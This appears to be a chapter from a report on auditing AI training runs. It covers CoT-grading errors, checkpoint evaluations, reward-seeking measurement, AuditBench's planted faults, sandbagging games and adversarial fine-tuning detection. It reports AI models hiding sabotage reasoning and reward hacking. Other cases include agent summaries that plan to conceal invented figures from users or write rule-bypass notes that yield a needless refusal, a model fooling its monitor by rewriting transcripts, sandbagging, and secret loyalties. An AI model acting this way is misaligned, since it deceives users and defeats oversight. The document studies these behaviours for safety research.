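A grader can have sound code and still receive information that its designers meant to withhold. An auditor who reads only the grader's code will miss the mistake if it is in the software that passes transcripts to the grader. Training records can show what the grader received. The best-documented mistake of this kind involves the chain of thought, which Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to keep out of the reward for their recent models. Both later discovered that some of their graders could read it.

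### Why developers keep reasoning out of the reward

Suppose a booking fails, and the airline's AI agent writes in its chain of thought that the customer will be happier if it says the booking worked. A grader that reads this can give the chat a low score. Training may then teach the model to stop giving false confirmations, or to keep giving them without writing down why. In the second case, customers are no better off, and the airline has lost an easy way to notice the problem.

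In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to monitor a more advanced model for reward hacking during its training. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it had only the actions and outputs. The news site Forkast reports that UK AISI found the same with GPT-5.6 Sol. In 76% of the runs in which Sol actively continued an act of sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage but did not disclose it.

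Monitoring of this kind can work even if the chain of thought is incomplete. Anthropic says in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that it has little confidence that any leading model describes its reasoning fully and accurately. It makes the weaker claim that a model usually has to write down its steps if a task takes many of them, so it would struggle to plan anything complicated without leaving a trace. When Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, so its choice of words probably didn't contain hidden information.

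### How the graders came to read it

Anthropic reports that a technical error let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task). The affected episodes involved office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and maths tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't explain how staff found the error.

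Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, lists two earlier incidents of this kind in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Graders could see Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to prevent this. A separate error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training.

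Redwood Research thinks someone could have caught the 8% error by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received, if they knew it wasn't supposed to receive reasoning. The chance of 100 random episodes including no affected ones is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. For the smaller error, 100 samples would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected episode, and an auditor would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance. Sampling more heavily from the end of training would have helped catch the smaller error.

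Redwood Research also suggests an automated test that can run on many episodes. The test changes only the chain of thought in a saved episode, then has the grader score the episode again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader is using the chain of thought. Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic could have built a fairly reliable check in a couple of person-weeks.

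Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that OpenAI built an automatic check and ran it on past training runs. OpenAI found that language-model graders had read the chain of thought during limited parts of training for several released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes.

Before this came out, Redwood Research had congratulated OpenAI on apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. It drew this conclusion because OpenAI's models, such as o3, wrote quite openly about their intent to misbehave, and because it had heard that OpenAI staff were working hard on the issue. The conclusion was reasonable but wrong for some of the later models, and nobody could have reached the right one without looking at the training pipeline.

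### Looking for the effect on the models

OpenAI then tested whether the accidental grading had made its models' reasoning less useful to a monitor. It compared scores from graders that could read the reasoning with scores from graders that could not. These agreed about as often as scores from two graders that both lacked the reasoning but had slightly different instructions.

OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score, which *Monitoring Monitorability* defines as the share of bad behaviour a monitor catches multiplied by the share of good behaviour it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. It has since released test data and code, so other developers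 can report the same score.

OpenAI also described experiments in which researchers deliberately let a grader read the reasoning. All but one of these exposed more samples than the accident had in any released model, and the researchers found no substantial change in the features of the reasoning they examined.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that the grading was unlikely to have had large effects. The news had raised extra concern about deploying the models, and the reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of it. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down only then. The penalty would apply to 0.1% of 1.5% of the episodes, or 15 in a million. (The review says 150 in a million, apparently by mistake.) The two graders would still agree almost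 all the time, and the monitorability score might not change, but the model could learn never to mention the subject.

Redwood Research guesses that the training run might have involved ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If so, this scenario's fifteen in a million would come to about 150 million tokens. OpenAI keeps the real scale confidential, and its staff told the reviewer that the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

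Redwood Research puts the chance that the grading suppressed such evidence at perhaps 3%. Its main complaint is that OpenAI put too little emphasis on the consequences if it did. Researchers might have missed evidence of misalignment, and later models that learn from this model's outputs might inherit the problem. Redwood also warns against worrying only about accidental grading. Learning from older models' reasoning and training on final answers can also change a model's reasoning, and either might matter more than a grader that read 1.5% of episodes.

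Whether the evidence is convincing also depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood Research judged the report reasonable if OpenAI's unexplained statements were true, but "absolutely not convincing" if OpenAI might have selected its evidence. An adversarial audit assumes such selection is possible, so it would need the underlying data.

The effect on Anthropic's models is even less clear. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of the runs with long chains of thought, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. The accidental grading might have taught it to conceal more, but a more capable model might be better at this anyway. Comparing it with Opus 4.6 doesn't help much, because the same error occurred in Opus 4.6's training. Anthropic says it does not know whether the error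 significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning.

A reviewer with access to the training pipeline can establish in an afternoon that a grader read the model's reasoning, but the effect on the model may stay uncertain even after a lot of testing. If a developer claims that its reward never depends on the chain of thought, a reviewer can best check this by looking at the grader's input. A normal monitorability score only weakly supports the claim.

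### Apollo's proposal for training-run assessments

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should routinely review how leading developers train their models. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it intends to carry out such reviews. Its argument is about scheming. A finished model, it says, can hide a harmful goal only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier checkpoint might be less skilled at hiding the goal or more open about it. Apollo proposes three kinds of review.

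| Review | What outsiders examine | What it can show | Confidential information at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluation | Answers and full reasoning from checkpoints | Whether a tendency appeared during training and later went out of sight | Reasoning that rivals could use to train their own models, if they got enough of it |
| Data inspection | Training data, environments, reward models and saved episodes | Whether training rewarded the fault, and where | Methods and settings that an evaluator could pass on in a sentence |
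| Process review | A log of what the developer noticed and what it changed | How often the developer responded to a warning sign by training the model again | Less, because the developer can redact the log |

Checkpoint evaluations are the easiest to start. A developer can run an outsider's tests on its own computers and send back the transcripts, although Apollo would rather question the checkpoints directly and follow up on anything odd. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that when researchers gave checkpoints of Mythos Preview a half-finished attempt to compromise research, an early one continued it in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%. An auditor can't tell from these figures whether the model had become less willing or just more careful.

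A data inspection might show whether a fault appeared in the training episodes themselves, rather than only in tests, and whether the model earned reward for it. The cause also matters, because one bad dataset is fairly easy to remove compared with a slight pressure spread over hundreds of environments. Apollo worries that a rushed developer will prefer to blame a single dataset. Data inspection is also the only one of these reviews likely to have caught the accidental grading, because the evidence was in the grader's input.

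It is also the most sensitive. Developers can stop outsiders from copying a large dataset by having them work on company computers, but they can't stop evaluators from remembering the ideas they see. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Alternatively, the evaluator could write instructions for a language model that searches the data, and the developer could run the model and return only the scores. This protects the data well, but it doesn't stop the developer from leaving some of the data out.

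### How repeated fixes can hide a fault

Process reviews address a problem that a complete copy of the training data might not reveal. When a developer sees a fault during training, it may repair a grader, add data or go back to an earlier checkpoint. Any one of these can be reasonable, but if the developer keeps trying until the warning sign disappears, it is selecting for models that don't show it.

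Suppose each attempted fix has a 10% chance of removing the fault, a 5% chance of hiding it, and an 85% chance of doing neither. A single attempt is unlikely to hide the fault. But if the developer keeps trying until it can no longer see the fault, the fault is still there in one case out of three, because 5% is a third of 15%. These numbers are invented, but the risk is real whenever the developer can't tell a removed fault from a hidden one. Apollo is most concerned about chains of thought. If a developer responds to alarming reasoning with examples of nicer reasoning often enough, the result is hard to distinguish from grading the reasoning directly.

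Anthropic says it does not train models directly against its training monitors, alignment audits or monitoring of models in use. When one of these reveals a fault, staff build a separate small test for it, then train the model on data that differs from both the test and the check that found the fault. The model might still learn to hide the fault from the small test, but the original monitoring and audits would have a fair chance of detecting it.

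Anthropic followed this approach when Mythos Preview misbehaved during early use inside the company. Staff added training environments that penalise the model for giving itself extra permissions or taking destructive shortcuts, and did not adjust these environments in response to evaluation results. Anthropic accepts that its monitors still influence training indirectly, because they determine what gets fixed. An outside reviewer could use the log to check whether the separation held and to count the attempts. It is less clear what the reviewer should conclude from the count because, as Apollo Research admits, nobody yet knows how much of this fixing is too much.

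### Are faults easier to see during training?

Apollo's case depends on scheming being easier to detect during training than in the finished model. Apollo says it is "very uncertain" about this, and that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge from ordinary training. The available evidence is about related faults and is mixed.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) follows o3 through part of its training, before any safety training. "Metagaming" here means reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored when the grading or monitoring is not part of the task's scenario. The model did this increasingly as training went on. In alignment tests, the share of runs in which it wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

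OpenAI then compared a late checkpoint from this stage with the released o3. In a test that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had started behaving well for good reasons or had stopped writing about its graders. An auditor who saw only the released model would have had little idea of how the checkpoint behaved, which is a strong argument for checkpoint evaluations.

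The other tests give Apollo's argument less support. On an impossible coding task, metagaming hardly changed, going from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where a high score would supposedly stop the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Misbehaviour in that test rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, so auditors would have been more likely to find it in the released model.

Reviewing training can also miss risks, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. It did not realise how risky the model was until staff began to use it. During training, its monitor had shown only reward hacking that loosely resembled the risky behaviour. The monitor was fairly good, and a key part of it caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks. It was easier to fool when Mythos Preview could rewrite a transcript up to 50 times and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds. About 40% of the hacks then fell below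 the level that would count as a severe problem.

Even when the signs appear during training, they can be hard to read. o3 came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it, and OpenAI's researchers noticed only after reading many transcripts. Checkpoint evaluations still seem worth doing, since they take little effort and can run alongside training without delaying a release. Data inspections require much more work from a developer, so the uncertainty about the premise is a bigger problem there.

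### Testing whether training made a model seek reward

As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that does what its grader rewards will behave identically to one that does what its developer wants. This is the CoinRun problem again, with the grader's approval as the model's substitute goal. Reading the chain of thought only partly helps to tell the two apart. In one set of tests on two o3 checkpoints, the model reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts but aimed its final action at the grader in 39–42%.

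Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tell the two apart by changing what the model believes about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs. The method has four steps:

1. Describe an imaginary world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
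2. Have a language model turn the description of each authority's wishes into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers.
3. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents in which the preferences are swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

The resulting measure, the grader gap, is how often the model shows a given behaviour when only the grader wants it, minus how often it does so when only the other authority wants it. A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader.

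The documents describe a second authority because, when they described only one, models tended to assume that the others would agree with it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. The researchers could instead have put the grader's wishes in the prompt, but models sometimes recognise this as a test. The documents describe only what people and graders want, not how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

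To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps favoured the authority each model had been trained to please. They also measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. Its average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The gap changed much less in a second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood Research's view that this model had learned to hack less thoroughly.

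The researchers then tested o3 checkpoints from before safety training, starting with harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, while results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. The researchers next tested honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without it.

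| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The later checkpoint still mostly did what the grader rewarded. Without any of these documents, it broke the promise about as often as in the 87% condition, so it was the belief that the grader rewards honesty that changed its behaviour. This is a concern for honesty tests, because a model like this may behave honestly in a test because it believes that honesty is rewarded, and then stop when it believes that something else is.

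Comparing the two checkpoints links the change to training. Testing only the later one would have revealed the 78-point gap, but not that most of it had developed since the earlier checkpoint. The comparison doesn't show which environments or graders were responsible, so an auditor would need to inspect the data to find out.

The results also don't show that the released o3 behaves this way, since it had safety training afterwards. They cover mainly coding tasks, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The researchers also can't rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one authority for an unrelated reason. To repeat the experiment, an auditor needs permission to retrain the checkpoints, which many checkpoint evaluations don't require. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, recommends auditing checkpoints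 for reward-seeking because the researchers expect the problem to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning.

### The notes that GPT-5.6 Sol left for itself

Training records can also contain evidence that users of the finished product would never see. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had written improper instructions into the summaries that an agent uses to continue a long task (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves*). The instructions were read by a later instance of the same model continuing the same task, although press reports often described them as messages to future versions of the model.

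One case involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was still in training. Infobae's *OpenAI descubre que sus modelos de IA dejaban notas a sus sucesores* (2026) describes an agent that was building a financial model and could not find the historical data the user had asked for. It suggested making up reasonable figures for 2024 and told its successor to be transparent only if the user asked. Another agent, compiling a directory of suppliers, noticed that its sources might not match their labels. It advised mentioning this in the final answer only if necessary. OpenAI found such behaviour in 2.15% of the Sol summaries it examined from that training run, according to Libero's *Non dire cosa è successo*.

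A behavioural test could miss the invented figures if it checked only that the spreadsheet was complete. A test that compared the figures with their source would find them, but only the summary shows that the agent knew about the problem and planned not to mention it.

In a separate training run, for an unreleased model in OpenAI's Astra family, the records were almost the only evidence. After OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, a search of the data found 27 summaries containing instructions that resembled attempts to get round the model's rules. One included an instruction to ignore the developer's messages, but the next instance carried on with its task. Another included a limit of 30 words and no sources for the answer. The next instance followed it and gave a short refusal instead of the medical literature review the user wanted.

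When OpenAI generated the 27 summaries again from the beginning, the instructions its Astra model had written to itself for bypassing restrictions never reappeared, according to *OpenAI обнаружила, как невыпущенная Astra сама писала себе инструкции для обхода ограничений* (2026). When OpenAI restarted from the point where the instructions had begun, they reappeared less than 1% of the time. An auditor who repeated the same tasks would almost certainly have found nothing. The cause is uncertain. OpenAI suspects a connection to a fault that appeared at the same time and made the model keep writing after a summary should have ended, but has not shown one.

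OpenAI says it has since improved the grading behind Sol's training. An auditor would want to know whether agents now tell users about missing data or have merely stopped writing such plans in their summaries. For now, OpenAI may be the only one to check. Its new procedure for disclosing these cases does not require independent experts to examine each one (Origo, *A mesterséges intelligencia rejtélyes üzeneteket hagyott az utódainak*, 2026).

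## Experiments with deliberately planted faults

When auditors find no hidden fault in a real model, they usually can't tell whether there was none or they missed it. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a fault. One team trains a model to misbehave, and a second team, which doesn't know what the fault is, searches for it. An airline could test its auditors by training a copy of its booking agent to talk passengers out of claiming compensation and seeing whether the auditors notice. Repeating the search with different tools and levels of access shows which help.

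These experiments work only if the searchers can't find the fault by a shortcut. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a blinded test in which GPT-6 Astra looked for planted flaws in medical prediction models. The flaws were in the software that answered GPT-6 Astra's queries, so an odd error message could have revealed them. Before the test, the researchers checked that flawed and clean models answered every query in the same form.

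People carried out the first searches for planted faults. In one 2025 game, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in how it was scored during training. Goyal and colleagues note that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send it queries failed. People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time, which allows thousands of searches.

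### How AuditBench works

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models for such searches. All are versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in ordinary chat, while others appear only with certain subjects or users. One model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

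The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the search too easy. The researchers therefore collected confessions, had a language model rewrite them to remove the admissions, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. A stricter version of this training also penalised the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession gives 56 models.

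The searcher was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model being audited, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to reduce its findings to at most ten guesses. A run succeeded if a second language model judged that any of the guesses captured the planted behaviour. The agent made 16 runs on each audited model, for a total of 896 runs per set-up.

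| Tool | How it works | Uses the model's internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | The agent writes the first words of the model's answer, such as the start of a private note, and the model continues | No |
| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message instead of its own, and may bring up subjects from its training | No |
| Text completion | The model continues a piece of raw text outside any conversation | No |
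| Petri | A separate auditing program holds test conversations, and the agent reads about the 50 most suspicious | No |
| Steering | Software adds a pattern to the model's activations that should make it more honest or readier to confess | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | A second network breaks activations down into features with readable labels | Yes |
| Logit lens | Software converts activations from a middle layer into the words they point towards | Yes |
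| Activation oracle | A language model describes the activations in ordinary sentences | Yes |

### Which tools helped

With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Prefilling, user sampling and text completion made almost no difference in their plain form, at 34.5% to 35.0%. When a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the answers, success rose to 58.0% for text completion, 53.2% for user sampling and 51.6% for prefilling.

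These were the three best tools, and all are black-box. However, they require control over the raw text the model receives, so a journalist with an ordinary chat window could not use them.

White-box tools had mixed results. With the milder training against confession, the five tools raised success on average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, but left it at about 34% on models trained on conversations. On models with the stricter training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering towards honesty did worst, bringing the overall success rate down to 22.3%.

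The way the researchers planted a fault mattered at least as much as the tool. Text completion with support succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training and 82.6% on those with the stricter training. Since the overall figure is 58.0%, the success rate on models trained on conversations must have averaged only about 31%. This makes sense, because a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own fault may well produce something similar when asked to continue a text. Training data seldom describes real faults this extensively.

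The hardest models to audit were those trained on conversations and given the stricter training against confession. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat on these models, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group of models best resembles a future model whose fault was not planted, so the 58.0% figure is not a good estimate of how often auditors would find such a fault.

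### Why good evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by checking whether their output contained useful clues. Some tools that did well on this test gave the agent little help. The researchers call this the "tool-to-agent gap".

The agent never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could use prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new.

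Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with only ordinary chat. They were more likely to find the model that agreed with users' mistakes, doing so in 41 of 64 runs compared with 17, but less likely to find the model that withheld information to protect animals, doing so in 37 runs compared with 60. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults.

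The agent could also see the right clue and misread it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries plainly described another model growing more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation, and the agent took this for sycophancy.

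White-box tools did sometimes help. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. It found it in 15 runs using prefilling with support, so even here it did not need access to the model's internals.

A more capable agent would probably make better use of all these tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the need for support may shrink. For now, showing that a tool's output contains the answer is weak evidence that an audit using the tool will find it.

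### Does deeper access give better audits?

The argument for white-box access is that it gives auditors evidence they cannot get from a model's outputs. But AuditBench's agent did worse with more access, because it had a limited budget and couldn't tell which evidence to ignore. An ideal auditor would never have this problem, since it could ignore any unhelpful evidence. Similarly, Goyal and colleagues found that lie detectors using the model's internal layers did slightly worse than those using only its word probabilities on one kind of lie that was absent from the detectors' training.

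Deeper access therefore does not always give better audits in practice. Better tools might change that, and there has been some progress since AuditBench came out. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) prepared hundreds of models with known behaviours and trained a single small add-on to the models' weights to make each model describe the behaviours it had learned. With this tool, AuditBench's agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool.

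The size of that lead is uncertain, since Sheshadri and colleagues' own figure for their best black-box tool is 58.0%. But an add-on that at least matches the best black-box tools is a big improvement on the earlier white-box ones. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) then improved the training by including blends of the example models, which raised the rate at which the add-on named AuditBench's hidden behaviours by 4.7 percentage points.

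Methods that translate a model's internal activity into text are less reliable. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether such methods could identify the true account of an activation. They ranked it above accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent account of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, they ranked the true one higher only 56% to 64% of the time. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims, but found that training these translators longer can make them worse at some auditing tasks. An auditor could use such a translation as a lead, but shouldn't treat it as proof.

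AuditBench also left out retraining, one of the main benefits of white-box access. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used retraining as a test in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small share of its parameters change, usually 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should more readily learn to show it than one that doesn't.

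Kane and colleagues tried this on five pairs of small models, in which one model misbehaved only when told that nobody would review its answers. Ten kinds of prompt-based attack failed to distinguish the models in each pair, but limited retraining distinguished them in all five. They also tried it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an ordinary open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the trainable parameters brought out 64% as much of this behaviour as full training did. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that nobody had found in the model, the figure was zero.

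To use this method, an auditor has to guess the behaviour but not the situation that triggers it. That would suit a compliance audit, where the rule already defines the prohibited behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

Another objection to AuditBench is that its faults are artificial. Sheshadri and colleagues accept this, but point out that such narrow training tends to change a small and readable part of a model. If so, white-box tools should find planted faults more easily than faults that emerge gradually from ordinary training, which makes their weak results on AuditBench look worse. However, text completion had an advantage on the document-trained models that it might not have with a real fault. Artificial faults therefore make AuditBench a less certain guide to real audits, but do not clearly favour either kind of access. The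 planted faults are also far from the worst case, since none uses the cryptographic methods that can make a backdoor undetectable.

Planting a fault can introduce others by accident. When Sheshadri and colleagues searched the agent's transcripts for unplanned behaviour, they found that some models continued past the end of their answer and invented the user's reply. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled. They traced it to a mistake in the stricter training against confession, where 11.2% of the examples rewarded a user's message instead of an answer. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. A planted fault can also be too weak. AuditBench includes a second set of models based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B, and Kane and colleagues used only the seven that showed their planted behaviour clearly enough.

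### What the investigator was not allowed to see

AuditBench's most important limitation for deciding what access auditors need is that its agent could not see the training data, code or records. The experiment therefore compares black-box with white-box access but does not test outside-the-box access. Reading the 40,000 documents would have revealed the fault almost immediately.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested an agent that did have access to training data. Some AI companies let customers train a model further on their own examples, and a malicious customer can use this to remove the model's safeguards. The researchers carried out eight such attacks, choosing ones in which no single example looked harmful, and also trained five models on innocent data. Their agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, audited each of the 13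 models 20 times, scoring risk from 0 to 10.

| What the agent could use | Attacks detected, with 1% of innocent models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Conversations with the model before and after the customer's training | 1.4% |
| The customer's training data | 23.1% |
| Both of these, harmful test questions adapted to the attack, summaries of the data, and a tool for running code | 56.2% |

One attack shows why the training data helped so much. The customer had taught the model a cipher, and the model gave harmful answers only to questions written in it. The agent learned the cipher from three training examples, used it to ask how to make a bomb, and decoded the answer. Without the data, an auditor would have had to guess the cipher.

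These results probably overstate how much access to the training data would help in auditing a developer's own model. A customer's dataset is small enough for an agent to summarise in full, and the agent knew that any fault came from that dataset. A developer's training data is far larger, and a fault may come from the reward rather than from any example. Still, the gain from 1.4% to 23.1% is much bigger than any white-box tool achieved in AuditBench.

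### False accusations

AuditBench did not measure how often its agent would report a fault in a sound model. Every model had a planted fault, and the researchers told the agent this in its instructions and did not penalise wrong guesses. An agent that made nine wrong guesses and one correct one got full marks. Some guesses marked wrong may have been right, because the researchers had not removed the faults that Llama already had.

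In a real audit, the model may have no serious fault, and an auditor who always reports one is useless. The UK AI Security Institute therefore included models that were not sandbagging in the game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming to hide an ability. A red team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret signal. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them had odd habits, such as using double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A blue team had to decide which models were sandbagging.

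In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could question the models and examine their activations, but not retrain them. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It was over 90% confident that each of the three innocent models was sandbagging, and the only model it recommended for release was one of the two sandbaggers. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. It caught the sandbagger it had missed and cleared one innocent model, but reversed its correct verdict on the other sandbagger, and so finished with two out of five correct. Five models and one blue team are too few to estimate an error rate, but the results show that a careful audit can misclassify most of the models it examines.

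*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with models trained to secretly serve one person or organisation. Auditors using five black-box techniques never detected the loyalty without knowing whom the model served, even if they knew what triggered it. With that knowledge, an automated auditor brought out loyal behaviour in 40% to 70% of its conversations with the trained models, but it also got loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations with one model that had no such training.

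Shenoy and colleagues' add-on has the same weakness. With it, the institute's two sandbagging models reported something like sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, which is encouraging because the blue team had struggled to identify them. But models that were not sandbagging also reported it in 15.8% of their answers. The researchers say that the add-on often makes models falsely report behaviours it learned about in training.

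Egler and colleagues' results show how much the tolerance for false alarms can affect the detection rate. They ran 100 audits of innocent models, so a 1% false alarm rate means one mistaken audit. Raising the threshold enough to avoid that mistake cut the detection rate with all the tools from 56.2% to 6.2%. Audits with a smaller set of tools, which excluded the summaries and the code tool, still detected 45.3% of attacks with no false alarms.

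An auditor who knows both error rates can work out how much a result should change the estimated chance that a model is faulty. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and an audit catches 56.2% of faulty models and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. If the audit flags a model, the chance that it is faulty rises from 10% to 86%. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 5%. This calculation isn't possible for AuditBench, because nobody knows how often its agent would report a planted fault in a model that had none.

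### How context changes an automated auditor's findings

A model's results can also vary widely depending on which auditor tests it and what that auditor has read. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Audit tools of the trade* using Petri, in which an auditor model invents a situation and simulates everything in it, including the user and the tools. Judge models then score the tested model's behaviour from 1 to 10.

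Slater and colleagues planted no faults, so there was no correct score. They varied what the auditor could consult. In one condition, it had a real open-source codebase to make its scenarios more realistic. In another, it had transcripts of the tested model attempting a related benchmark. These are the average scores for reward hacking, from about 20 audits for each combination:

| Auditor and tested model | No extra material | With a codebase | With past transcripts |
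|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 testing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 testing itself | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5 appears to reward hack almost never or very often, depending on the auditor and the material it is given to read. The transcripts seem to have raised the reward-hacking scores mainly because they came with the benchmark's abstract, which describes the kind of test that tempts models to cheat. Most of the increase remained when the auditor got only the abstract. With a different description of reward hacking, the transcripts no longer raised the scores, but a set of codebases still lowered them for three of the four pairs. Neither the transcripts nor the codebases had a consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful requests.

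It is unclear why a codebase lowers the scores. It may lead the auditor to write less tempting scenarios, in which case the lower score understates real misbehaviour. Or models may cheat less when a task looks real, in which case the higher score overstates how much they cheat in use. An auditor could investigate this by giving the model the same fixed scenarios with and without realistic details.

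Until researchers understand these effects, reports of automated audits should name the auditor model and list what it was given to read. Auditors can compare two systems only if they use the same set-up for both, and even then the ranking may depend on the set-up. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models before starting the main study. They had to drop some of their own results because GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards treated requests to test for harmful compliance as a possible cybersecurity risk and blocked them, but only when the model didn't have the codebase.

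## Audits without the operator's cooperation

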